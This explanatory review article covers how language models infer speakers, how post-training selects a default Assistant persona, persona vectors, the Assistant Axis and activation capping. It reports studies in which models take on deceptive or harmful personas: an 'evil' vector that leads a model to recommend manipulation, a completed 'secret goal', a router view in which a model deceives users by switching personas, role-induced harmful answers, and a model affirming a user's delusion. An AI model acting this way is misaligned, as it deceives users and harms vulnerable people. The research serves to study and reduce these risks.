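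In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) gave the same Llama model between 0 and 128 statements by one of three personas, followed by the words "Another statement about myself:". They described the model's activations at that point as a mixture of three typical patterns, one for each persona, with weights that add up to one. Each persona had a weight of a third when the context contained no statements, and the weight of the persona that made the statements rose to 0.95 when there were 128. They found the same trend in a second model.

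These weights look very much like p(persona | context), but they could reflect the topic as much as the person, because statements by one persona tend to share a subject and a vocabulary. The analysis also allowed only three candidates, while a real text could come from anyone. Most importantly, Yan and colleagues didn't test whether changing the weights in the language model changed its next statement. They ran that test only in small networks they had trained on artificial data such as dice rolls, where setting the mixture by hand moved the predictions towards those of the chosen mixture.

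### What a text gives away

Language models can infer some facts about an author from ordinary prose. In one experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo received about 300 words of each person's essays from old dating profiles and had to predict facts about the writer. It got gender right 86% of the time. It also predicted education and ethnicity better than it would have by relying on how common each group was, but not age or sexuality. The model may have been trained on some of the profiles, but it still identified gender about 80% of the time in student essays too recent to be in its training data.

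This shows that the information is available when someone asks for it. But a network might infer an author's gender only when asked about it, and not use it when continuing an essay. The speaker link requires the network to make the inference without being asked.

An early experiment with GPT-3 models came closer to that condition. The researchers placed a poem, a short story, a satire or an opinion piece in the context, then asked the model whether it agreed with various statements. Some of the statements expressed the view that an act is right if it follows a moral duty, whatever its consequences. After first-person stories, an earlier version of the model agreed with such statements less often. The researchers hadn't chosen the stories to make any point about ethics, and they suggested that the model had taken on a different persona.

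In a later version of the model, the same stories increased agreement with duty-based ethics, and so did the poems, satires and opinion pieces. This counts against the explanation that the model answers as the story's narrator, because we would then expect both versions to shift their answers in the same direction. The experiment shows that a harmless writing task can change a model's answers to unrelated moral questions, but not how.

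### Copying without a speaker

A model might do all of this without representing the speaker. Texts usually continue in the style they began in, so a model could do well by matching the style of what it has read and staying consistent with what it has written. After a few angry sentences, it would write more angry sentences without representing an angry person. This explanation also predicts accumulation, since a longer stretch of one style is a clearer pattern to continue.

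A model that represents the speaker and one that only copies from the text should make different predictions when the text turns to something new. Andreas imagines an author who believes that rutabagas, a kind of turnip, are sentient. A model can't predict this person's other beliefs by copying, because the text hasn't mentioned them. It must have learned which opinions people tend to hold together. The flat-earth enthusiast provides the same test. A model that only copies should produce more about the shape of the Earth, while one that represents the speaker should also predict doubts about the Moon landings.

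The answers by Professor Smith meet this condition fairly well, since describing a careful person improved answers on unrelated subjects. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, looked for the corresponding representation. They suggest that truthful writers share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, and that a model learns to treat them as a group. They trained linear probes on the activations of Alpaca, a 2023 chat model, as it read a question and before it answered. The best probe predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65% (F1 is a measure of accuracy that penalises both misses and false alarms). The probes' predictions improved as the model read more of the question.

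That score is well short of certainty, and Joshi and colleagues say that the probe was probably detecting the style of the question or a false assumption in it. A question such as "Why were the Moon landings faked?" is more likely to get an untruthful answer, and a probe could learn this even if the model had no representation of a speaker.

They therefore also trained small networks on arithmetic, where there was no style to detect. Each equation began with the name of an agent, and each operator had a true meaning and a false one, so one agent might use a symbol for addition and another for subtraction. In one version, two agents were truthful about nearly all the operators and two about almost none. In the other, each agent was truthful about a different set. A probe trained on half the operators had to predict truthfulness on the rest. It did better in the first version, where being truthful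 about some operators was a sign of being truthful about others. So a network can learn to distinguish kinds of sources and apply this to new material, if the training data contains such kinds. The agents' names were part of the text, however, so these networks didn't have to infer who was speaking.

Other results favour a simpler explanation. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct summarise news articles as 22 personas, then asked the model, in its default role, whether it had written each summary.

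In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, whether the model claimed a text as its own depended closely on how predictable the text was. The model claimed a persona's summaries less often the harder they were to predict from the default role relative to the persona's own role (r = −0.88 across ten personas). Apparent judgements of authorship may therefore rely on little more than how predictable the words are. But predictability can't fully explain the answers, because the model correctly denied writing passages it had memorised, which were the most predictable of all.

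The dice experiments suggest that a network can both recognise a source and copy from the text. Yan and colleagues trained small networks on rolls of loaded dice. Three common dice produced 90% of the sequences, and many rare dice produced the rest. The network identified which die was being rolled if it was a common one, but relied on how often each face had come up so far if it had never seen the die before. These two abilities used almost entirely separate parts of the activations. Erasing the part for common dice removed all of the network's gain from context on those dice, but only 12% of its gain on new ones. Erasing the other part removed 96% of the gain on new dice and 4% of the gain on common ones.

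If language models work in a similar way, they may recognise familiar kinds of speaker, such as the flat-earth enthusiast, but rely on the statistics of the text when the speaker is unlike anyone in the training data. The mixture formula describes only the first case, because it sums over personas learned in training.

Results from nonsense questions are the hardest to explain by copying. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* (Radmard, 2025) reports experiments in which a model first gave safe or dangerous advice, as instructed by a persona prompt. It then answered yes or no to questions such as whether teaspoons would whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami. The researchers moved only these questions and answers to a new context and tested the model on safety questions. Mistral Small 24B gave more probability to dangerous advice after the dangerous persona's answers than after random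 answers to the same questions. Answers collected after bad advice on one subject also affected advice on others.

Style and the questions themselves are unlikely to explain the effect, because a list of yeses and noes has almost no style and the questions were identical in each comparison. Agreeing that teaspoons whistle also doesn't commit anyone to giving bad medical advice. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* attributes the effect to the model both inferring a persona from the answers and staying consistent with it. On this view, consistency and inferring a speaker are compatible explanations, because the model has to infer a persona before it can be consistent with one.

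But the effect is delicate. The researchers had to select the questions whose answers best separated the two personas, and they measured small shifts in probability instead of reading the model's replies. Llama 3.1 8B gave mixed results. In Mistral, the effect reversed when the researchers kept the dangerous advice in the first context but removed the prompt that had called for it. Answers collected from that context then made later advice safer. Radmard suggests that the model had adopted a defensive persona in response to dangerous advice that nothing in the context explained. That may be so, but if each surprising result can be explained by proposing a new persona, researchers need an independent way to check which persona is present.

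## How does a chat model come to have a default persona?

Most people who use a chatbot encounter only one of the many personas its language model can produce, the Assistant. A base model has no default persona. It takes on the role of whoever seems to have written the text so far, as Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains. Given a question, a base model might answer it, or it might write more questions because the first one looked like the start of an exam paper.

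### From sample dialogues to post-training

The simplest way to make a base model act as an assistant is to give it the beginning of a transcript in which an assistant appears. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 prompt by Askell and colleagues that contains fourteen conversations in which a character called the Assistant is helpful. The user's question goes at the end, followed by the character's name, and the model writes the next line. This doesn't change the network, but the sample conversations make a helpful reply the most likely continuation, much as a page of flat-earth posts makes another such post likely.

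Post-training changes the network so that the Assistant appears even when no text introduces it. Developers then have to decide what the character should be like. Askell and colleagues wanted theirs to be helpful, honest and harmless. In a lecture on the history of character training, Lambert calls this arguably the first public specification of a chatbot's character. In 2022, Anthropic trained a model on people's preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, but left out honesty because its researchers thought other methods might teach it better. Later that year, it introduced a "constitution", a list of principles in plain language that the model uses to criticise and revise its own answers.

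By 2024, Anthropic was also training for personality. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes a description of the method by Amanda Askell, who worked on this training. In her account, researchers describe a trait, and the model then writes user messages that would bring it out, writes replies to them, and ranks the replies by how well they fit the description.

The textbook also shows how much a model's personality can change while its decision stays the same. Researchers trained a small Llama model to have various characters and asked each version where to buy steroids. Every version refused, as the original model had. The original said, "I can't help with that," while the sarcastic version joked that the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the poetic one talked about rivers carving stone.

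This training mostly affects text formatted as a conversation. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that normally shows whose turn it is to speak. Instead of writing a poem, the model treated the request as a line in a programmer's notebook file and filled in the file's technical details. The Assistant persona can also fail to appear within a conversation. When a user's whole message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with many lines of a Python script. In both cases the network was working normally, but it was writing something other than the Assistant's part.

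### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues call their theory of post-training the persona selection model, and they credit its main ideas to earlier writers, including Andreas and Janus. As Marks and colleagues state it, the theory has four parts:

1. Pre-training teaches a network a distribution over personas, which includes many possible versions of the Assistant. Some are helpful, and others are rude or manipulative.
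2. Post-training updates this distribution. Each training example pairs an input x with a reply y. It raises the weight of the versions that would answer x with y, and lowers the weight of the others.
3. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the conversation so far continue to affect which version of the Assistant appears.
4. The Assistant's traits are a key influence on how the chatbot behaves, so we can predict its behaviour by asking what the Assistant would do.

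The second part works like the formula for weighing up possible speakers, except that the evidence comes from training examples:

new weight of a persona ∝ old weight × p(y | x, persona)

The symbol ∝ means that we rescale the weights afterwards so that they add up to one.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Before post-training, the Assistant is helpful with probability 0.5, rude with probability 0.3 and manipulative with probability 0.2. In the first training example, a user asks the way to the station and the Assistant gives clear, polite directions. The helpful version would write this reply with probability 0.6, the manipulative one 0.5 and the rude one 0.1. In the second, a user is about to pay for a service they don't need, and the Assistant tells them they don't need it. The helpful and rude versions would each do this with probability 0.6, and the manipulative one 0.05.

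| | Helpful | Rude | Manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After the polite directions | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| After the honest advice | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The polite directions nearly eliminate the rude version, but they make the manipulative one slightly more likely, because a manipulator would be polite too. If the theory is right, post-training can leave an unwanted persona in place whenever no example distinguishes it from the wanted one.

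Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant explains everything a chatbot does. They accept that a network may simulate the character badly or, as with the notebook file, stop simulating it, and that post-training teaches new skills. For example, nobody in the pre-training data knows Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so on their account the network learns that the Assistant knows it. The Assistant can also differ between conversations. If a prompt contains a long series of exchanges in which the Assistant agrees to harmful requests, those exchanges are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant agrees to everything.

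Some of the evidence for the theory comes from behaviour that developers had no reason to train for. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 sometimes said it had made mistakes while using its own MacBook. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

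The remark about ancestors is weak evidence, because people usually write about sugar that way and a model could copy the phrase without representing a speaker. The blazer is more interesting because we would expect that sort of detail if the network had filled in the situation of a human shopkeeper, which would support both the speaker link and the theory.

### A character nobody had described

If the Assistant came from pre-training data, it is unclear from which part. In *the void*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) argued that the first assistants had almost nothing to draw on. According to a summary in *Jan's Shortform*, the argument starts from the fact that a base model learns to infer what kind of process produced a text. The training data contained plenty of examples of writing by novelists and forum users, but none by helpful AI assistants when developers first asked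 networks to predict what one would write.

A reader who meets Mr Ortiz can fill in the rest of him from what they know about grandfathers, but the network had no real examples of the character that the fourteen sample conversations implied. The instructions in the prompt and the training to be helpful, honest and harmless ruled out some behaviours but left most of the personality open, so the network had to fill in the rest from other sources. More of the character emerged over time as people wrote about chatbots and their writing entered the training data for later models, so each generation of assistants learned partly from descriptions of the one before.

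Science fiction is an obvious source for the missing details. In one test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning: "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", the goal of the AI in a well-known story about machines taking over the world. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this particular goal. The test shows what kind of text the network used to complete the description, but it doesn't show that the Assistant normally has a secret goal, since the researchers' words had already given it one.

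A 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues, cited by Marks and colleagues, gives more direct evidence. When the pre-training data contained more descriptions of AI systems behaving badly, the finished assistant behaved worse, and more descriptions of good behaviour made it behave better. How much this matters in practice is still in dispute. Replying to nostalgebraist's essay, Evan Hubinger agreed with nearly all of it but disagreed that talking about possible future alignment problems has a substantial effect. The experiment doesn't settle that, because the researchers deliberately increased the amount of text describing AI behaviour.

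### Finding a trait in the activations

The persona selection model implies that a network represents the traits of the character it is writing, and that these representations affect the words. In 2025, Chen and colleagues published a way to look for them that needs only a trait's name and a short description, such as "sycophancy: excessive agreeableness and flattery". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains how it works:

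1. A strong language model writes pairs of instructions, one that should bring the trait out and one that should suppress it.
2. The model under study produces responses under both kinds of instruction.
3. Researchers record its activations at a chosen layer and average them over all the tokens in each response.
4. They subtract the average for the responses that suppress the trait from the average for the responses that show it.

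In symbols, with a for the activations:

v = average a (trait shown) − average a (trait suppressed)

The result, v, is called a persona vector. Suppose a layer held only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) in flattering responses and (1, 1) in the others. The persona vector for flattery would be (2, 0), because only the first number's average differs between the two groups.

To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of this vector to the activations h each time it produces a token:

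h ← h + α × v

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. In the textbook's example, which uses a vector for "evil", the model's advice at α = 0.5 becomes slightly less ethical but mostly stays helpful. At 1.5 the model recommends manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm. Researchers don't yet know how much raising α can strengthen a trait, and some work suggests that very large values have less effect.

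Traits can also be combined. Feng and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied binding) made ten vectors, one for each end of the five main dimensions psychologists use to describe personality. For nine of the ten, the model's score on a personality measure changed almost linearly with α (R² above 0.94). The "outgoing" and "solitary" vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, and adding "inventive" to "outgoing" raised the model's scores for both extraversion and openness.

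These results support the output link for traits, because changing the activations changes what the model writes. Researchers can also use the same vectors without steering, to predict how strongly a reply will show a trait. They do this by measuring how far the activations at the last token of the prompt point along the trait's persona vector. The model hasn't started its reply at that point, so the measurement can't reflect the reply's style, although it may reflect the prompt's style.

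However, a trait describes only part of a speaker. A vector for dishonesty might make Mr Ortiz lie about his pain, but it wouldn't determine whether he exaggerates it or plays it down. Persona vectors provide little evidence about whether a network combines a character's traits with what the character knows and wants.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) is the most direct test of whether post-training selects from what the base model has already learned. The researchers extracted vectors for four traits at many points during the training of a base model. The vectors formed after about 0.22% of the training tokens, with traits that were common and simple in the training text appearing first. Adding these early vectors to the activations of the finished chat model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, also changed its behaviour, and vectors from later in pre-training had a stronger effect.

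The chat model still uses directions for traits that its base model learned in pre-training. Lu and colleagues found that even the direction that separates the Assistant from other characters exists in base models. But post-training also adds features. Marks and colleagues cite comparisons that found some in chat models with no counterpart in the base model, though these made up less than 1% of the total in one study. Many concerned typical chatbot behaviour, such as refusing requests. Marks and colleagues also warn that features learned in pre-training may be easier to interpret, in which case researchers would tend to overlook the new ones.

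### Comparing a text with what the Assistant would have written

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, a June 2026 study by Asvin G., suggests that a chat model's representation of the Assistant remains available in the background while the model plays another character, such as a pirate. In its default role, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judged whether it had written summaries produced in other roles, and it made the same judgements while playing those roles.

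The model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 personas, including a librarian, a dragon and Shakespeare. It then judged every summary 23 times, once as each persona and once as the Assistant, and the study recorded the probability it assigned to having written the summary. This probability averaged 0.78 when a persona judged its own summaries, and no other judge gave a persona's summaries a higher probability than the persona itself did.

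When the model answered as the Assistant, its default persona, it gave a lower probability to having written another persona's summaries the further that persona's activations were from the Assistant's (r = −0.88 across the 22 personas). The probability was 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's. Its answers in other roles were harder to explain. As a pirate, it gave a probability of 0.97 to having written the dragon's summaries, but as a dragon it gave only 0.30 to having written the pirate's. Similarity alone can't explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions.

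The study compared several possible rules. For judges that resembled the Assistant, such as the professor, it was enough to know how predictable the summary was to the judge. For the more distinctive judges, this quantity worked best:

advantage = H(text, Assistant) − H(text, judge)

H is the model's average uncertainty about the next token when it reads the text in a given role. If the model averages 2.0 units of uncertainty about a pirate's summary as the Assistant and 1.2 as a dragon, the dragon's advantage is 0.8. The larger this advantage, the more likely the model is to claim the summary as its own when playing the dragon. Knowing the model's uncertainty as the pirate didn't help predict this, even though the pirate was the real author.

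To test whether any third persona would serve as a standard of comparison, the study put each of the 22 personas in the Assistant's place in the formula. The Assistant ranked among the top three of the 23 candidates for seven of the eight most distinctive judges, but between 15th and 22nd for judges that resembled it. The base model ranked little better for these judges, between 11th and 19th. A rule that chose between the two kinds of comparison also predicted the answers of judges not used to fit it, though only moderately well (r = 0.47).

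Asvin G. interprets this as a test between two hypotheses, "I wrote this" and "the Assistant wrote this". In this account, a role is a shift away from the Assistant in the activations, so the Assistant is the one alternative that a model can reach from any role. This would help explain why a model might fall back on the Assistant when a role weakens. But being in the top three is a lower standard than being the only persona that works. The study also covers only one model and one type of text, and it didn't test the proposed mechanism.

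The study's interventions show that uncertainty affects these judgements, but they don't show that the model compares the summary with the Assistant either. Pushing the activations far enough in one direction along an axis associated with uncertainty made the model claim nearly every summary, including those written by people. Pushing them far enough the other way made it deny writing nearly all of them. Most of this effect came from changing the activations for the instructions before the summary. Changing only those for the summary itself made the model stop claiming even its own work, whichever direction was used.

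A simpler experiment tested how well the model predicts text in a role that its prompt doesn't mention. The model first answered a question about the stars under prompts to play a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. The experiment then measured how surprising each answer was to the same model under an ordinary assistant prompt. Over the first 20 tokens, the answers were two to three times as surprising as they were under the matching role prompt, but the gap had narrowed considerably by token 80. We would expect this if the weights in the speaker formula shifted from the Assistant to the role being played as evidence accumulated. However, a model that only copied the style of the text would also get better at predicting the answers, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

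### Is there anything behind the Assistant?

Even if the Assistant is a character, the network that writes it might have aims of its own. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views, which differ in where the goals behind a chatbot's behaviour come from:

| View | Where the goals come from |
|---|---|
| Shoggoth | The network has alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask |
| Router | A simple mechanism chooses between personas and can serve an aim that none of them has |
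| Actor | Another human-like persona plays the Assistant and may distort the part |
| Narrative | The network continues a story about the Assistant, and the plot may take a bad turn |
| Operating system | The network only runs the simulation, and all the goals belong to the personas |

Marks and colleagues illustrate the router view with a hypothetical network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the network to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The user would be deceived either way, but in the second case neither character has said anything dishonest, so a search for signs of lying in the Assistant's traits might find nothing.

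The views differ over an experiment with coin flips. The text, written entirely in the user's voice, says that the Assistant will do one task if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails. In one version, heads means a probability puzzle about dice and tails means helping to poison a city's water supply. When the text broke off just before the result, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. In many of the 50 versions, it favoured the outcome that led to the task the Assistant prefers, while its base model usually treated the two outcomes as about equally likely.

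Learning only what the Assistant is like should not change a network's predictions about a user's coin. The result therefore counts against the strictest version of the persona selection model, in which post-training only updates the network's beliefs about the Assistant. It does little to distinguish between the other views. The network might have acquired the Assistant's preferences as its own, as in the shoggoth view. Alternatively, the Assistant's traits might have carried over into other kinds of text, or the network might have learned to write stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer.

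The main argument for the operating system view is that a network has little need to develop new goals. Pre-training already teaches it to predict many kinds of people pursuing many kinds of aims. Post-training reinforces behaviour that a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly show, so the easy solution is to adapt an existing persona. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which produced wings and flippers by modifying the same forelimb bones.

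The argument gets weaker as post-training grows. Networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by trial and error, without any human games, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't have to come from a persona. Evidence is mixed on how much language models learn this way. In one study, they struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pre-training data, while in another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Developers expanded post-training substantially during 2025, and Marks and colleagues had not noticed their theory becoming less useful, though they describe this as an intuition. In the *persona selection model*, a shorter version of the post, Anthropic is confident that personas are an important part of how assistants behave today, but less sure that they are the whole explanation or will remain a good one.

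One reader of the post suggested that heavy training could instead keep changing the Assistant until it no longer resembled any character in the pre-training data, even though it had developed from one. Neither "mask" nor "neutral simulation" would then describe it well.

### Mistakes that no person would make

Chatbots also make errors that don't seem to belong to any human character. Some models that are good at advanced mathematics have written that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or miscounted the Rs in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. In its private reasoning, the model worked out that the equation was correct. Its reply first called the equation incorrect, then corrected this and apologised for the confusion.

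To explain such mistakes, Marks and colleagues imagine a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author might want the character to be wrong, might not know the right temperature, or might have some other purpose, such as sending the reader a coded message. Only the last case would be a problem for the persona selection model, because in the first two the author is still trying to write the character. They attribute the strawberry error to a gap in the network's knowledge.

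For the sum, they suggest that the network represents the Assistant in two conflicting ways, as knowledgeable and as likely to answer "no" to simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions. A reader offered a simpler explanation, that "no" is a good guess because most equations of the form X + Y = Z are false. Another replied that this may not be true of the equations people actually ask about.

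Inconsistent training could have the same effect on a larger scale. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* notes that the people whose preferences guide post-training disagree with one another and change their minds, and suggests that these conflicting signals could leave a wider range of possible Assistants. The model might then play noticeably different characters in different situations even though nothing has gone wrong in the network. No experiment has yet tied a particular inconsistency in a model's behavior to conflicting feedback.

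These explanations are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to refute. If human-like behaviour supports the theory and strange behaviour counts as a poor performance of a human-like character, mistakes can never count against it. The explanations would be more convincing if they led to predictions. For example, errors caused by ignorance should disappear as models become more capable, while errors caused by a conflict between two ideas of the Assistant should persist until developers change the training.

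### Predictions made in advance

A critic in the discussion of the post made a broader version of this complaint. Marks and colleagues cite emergent misalignment among their main evidence for the theory. In emergent misalignment, training a model on something such as insecure code makes it behave badly in general. They explain this by saying that someone who inserts security holes into code is more likely to be malicious. But the critic argued that if the model had stayed well behaved, they could have explained that too, by pointing out that most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm.

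Marks and colleagues replied that the examples in the training data look far worse than ordinary carelessness. They also argued that it doesn't matter if malicious programmers are rare, because the theory only predicts that malicious behaviour will become more common than before training. The critic was not persuaded about the code, but admitted that some related results were harder to dismiss.

Both sides are arguing about p(y | x, persona), the probability that a given character would write a given reply. The example of the polite directions used invented probabilities, but researchers can get real ones from a base model. They could use the model to estimate how likely a malicious programmer and a careless one are to write each piece of code, then predict the effect of training before it starts.

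Other critics accept the theory but worry about its implications. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* points out that pre-training data contain no examples of a superintelligent AI, so a model trained to that level will have to extrapolate how a superintelligent version of Claude would behave. It argues that the result may not be what people would want on reflection. This is the problem nostalgebraist described for the first assistants, but with more at stake. One commenter disagreed, arguing that developers can shape a model's values before it becomes that capable. The commenter thought that if such an AI later turned on people, it would probably be because its training had rewarded a character who only appeared to be good.

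## What makes a chat model leave its default persona?

Post-training makes the Assistant a chat model's default persona, but an ordinary conversation can move the model away from it even when nobody asks for another character. To study this, Lu and colleagues used activations from three open chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to build a measure of how close a model is to the Assistant at any moment.

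### The Assistant Axis

They listed 275 roles, ranging from editors and consultants to jesters, ghosts and hives. For each role, they combined five instructions to play it with 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 responses per role. Each model also gave 1,200 answers to the questions as itself.

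Another language model judged whether each response took on the role fully, partly or not at all. Lu and colleagues discarded the responses that did not take on the role at all and averaged the activations over the tokens of the rest. In all three models, the direction in which the roles differed most ran from fanciful characters, such as bards, to professional ones, such as analysts and reviewers. The models' ordinary responses lay almost at the professional end of this direction, but much nearer the middle of the other main directions.

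The Assistant Axis is a simpler version of this direction, calculated like a persona vector from average activations, a:

v = average a (default responses) − average a (fully played roles)

The position of any later response on the axis is how far its activations point along v. Responses with higher positions more closely resemble the model's default responses.

Steering the models along the axis changes what they write. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen. After they pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it wrote that it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. When told to be an economist, it wrote that it was born in São Paulo. Gemma rarely invented human characters and more often took on nonhuman ones. When pushed further, Llama and Gemma switched to a theatrical, mystical style.

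This supports the output link. The invented biographies also fit the speaker link, since a change of tone alone would not lead Qwen to invent a birthplace. But a position on the axis shows only how closely a response resembles the Assistant's. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, so the position does not identify which character has replaced it.

The axis also affects the output of base models. Lu and colleagues extracted it from chat models, added it to the activations of two base models, and had those models complete phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant produced more completions about therapists and consultants and fewer about people with a religious calling. The completions also described the speaker as friendly or kind more often. The Assistant therefore seems to draw on helpful human characters that the network learned before post-training,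 and to take on the identity of an AI only later.

A second comparison is less informative. Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma on the chat version's responses, and the two networks' average activations for each role were almost identical. But we would expect similar activations because both networks were processing the same text.

### Which conversations move the model

To see how a chat model's persona shifts during a conversation, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user. They wrote 20 characters for these models to play, five each for coding, writing, therapy-like talk and the nature of AI. One was a perfectionist graduate student who wrote to the chat model late at night, when no therapist was available. Each character had 20 topics to discuss, which gave 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. The chat model received no instruction about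 its role.

All three chat models stayed close to the Assistant persona during coding and most writing tasks. They ended up much further from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI's nature. This happened whichever of three language models played the user. Gemma also moved away during some writing tasks, probably because users asked for particular creative voices. Llama moved most when the subject was AI.

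The model tended to be close to its default Assistant persona when users asked for checklists, technical explanations, edits or practical advice. It tended to be farther away after users told it to stop hedging about its own nature, asked it to describe what it experienced, asked for a rough or ironic voice, or described their own distress.

A model with a low position can still be acting as the Assistant. A warm reply to the pottery student may be what the Assistant should write, and it would still differ in style from answers to questions about sharing credit. The simulated users may also have caused more drift than real ones would, because their instructions gave "evoking interesting persona behavior" as the purpose of the conversation. That can't explain the difference between coding and therapy conversations, which used the same instruction.

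### The latest message or the whole conversation?

Lu and colleagues then tested how well a single user message predicts the next response's position on the axis, and how far that position has moved since the previous response. They converted about 15,000 messages per model into numbers representing their meaning and used a regression to make both predictions. R², the share of the variation explained, was between 0.53 and 0.77 for the position but only about 0.10 for the change.

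They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and not on where the model was before. An invented example shows why the two R² values can differ so much:

| Position on the axis | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | Turn 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a spreadsheet | 9.8 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Talking about loneliness | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

We can tell from any message in the second conversation that the position is about 4, but not why it fell from 4.1 to 3.8.

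A model that read each message afresh, without regard to the earlier conversation, could produce this pattern. Suppose that F is the R² for the position, that ρ is the correlation between the effects of neighbouring messages, and that everything else varies independently from turn to turn. Then a message's effect on position predicts the change with

R² for the change = (1 − ρ)²F / (2(1 − ρ)F + 2(1 − F))

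If F is 0.65, this gives about 0.33 when neighbouring messages are unrelated and 0.10 when their effects correlate at 0.55. A correlation of that size is plausible because users mostly stay on one subject, so the reported figures could arise without any influence from earlier turns.

But they don't rule out such influence. If the model accumulates evidence about who is speaking, its position should shift at first and then level off once one speaker is nearly certain. After that, any typical message would predict the position, and the small remaining changes would be mostly noise. The regression is evidence only against a simpler kind of accumulation, in which each message moves the model a certain distance from its previous position, because then the message should predict the change well.

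Lu and colleagues acknowledge that user messages also depend on the conversation so far. A user complains that the model is "still hedging" only after it has hedged, so the latest message contains information about earlier turns. The regressions also did not include the model's previous position as a predictor, so they can't show how much it would have improved the predictions. A better test would put the same message at the end of different conversations.

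### From drift to harm

Another experiment in the study comes closer to that test. Lu and colleagues started conversations with Qwen in 2,750 ways, each time giving it one of the 275 roles and an unrelated question. They then asked one of 440 harmful questions, covering every combination of opening and harmful question. The further Qwen's first response was from the Assistant, the more often it then gave harmful answers. The correlation was moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52, so the first response's position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation.

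Qwen rarely gave a harmful answer when its first response had been close to the Assistant persona. When the first response had been far from it, the result depended on the role, and demons gave harmful answers more often than angels. Lu and colleagues suggest that leaving the Assistant persona makes harmful traits possible but not inevitable. The experiment also shows that something before the latest message affects the answer, although the instruction to play the role was still in the context when the harmful question arrived.

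In another conversation, Qwen began in the role of a dishonest information broker and then answered a series of ordinary practical questions. Its position on the axis gradually returned to the normal range for the Assistant. The user then asked for help getting a fake passport, and Qwen refused in only half of the runs. Without any role, the three models had given harmful answers to a broad set of such questions less than 5% of the time. The earlier conversation apparently still affected Qwen's behaviour in a way its position on the axis didn't show.

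### Activation capping

If low positions lead to harm, preventing them should reduce it. Constant steering towards the Assistant might also make the model less capable, so Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which changes the activations only when they fall below a floor:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activations at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis, and τ is the floor. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2v to h, which raises the position to 5. A position of 7 does not change because it is already above the floor.

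Lu and colleagues capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, and set the floor at the 25th percentile of the positions from the experiment with roles. On prompts that assigned harmful roles, this reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's summary of the research puts the reduction at "roughly 50%". Scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence stayed about the same. But they used the same tests to choose the layers and the floor, so capping might do somewhat less well on new ones.

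They also replayed some of the worst conversations. In one, a user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." With capping, it gave more cautious answers about AI consciousness and did not encourage the delusion. In another, Llama presented itself as a companion to an isolated user and failed to recognise a mental health emergency. The capped version recognised the distress and suggested that the user contact other people.

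These replays show that a model's position on the axis influences how it responds to a vulnerable user. They don't show how the conversations would have gone with a capped model, because the user's messages were replies to the uncapped one. A person who received more careful answers from the start might have written different messages.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that floors calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages. If a model's ordinary responses in a language lie below the English floor, capping changes them even when the model hasn't drifted. Position on the axis therefore depends on the language as well as on which character is speaking.

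### Long coding sessions

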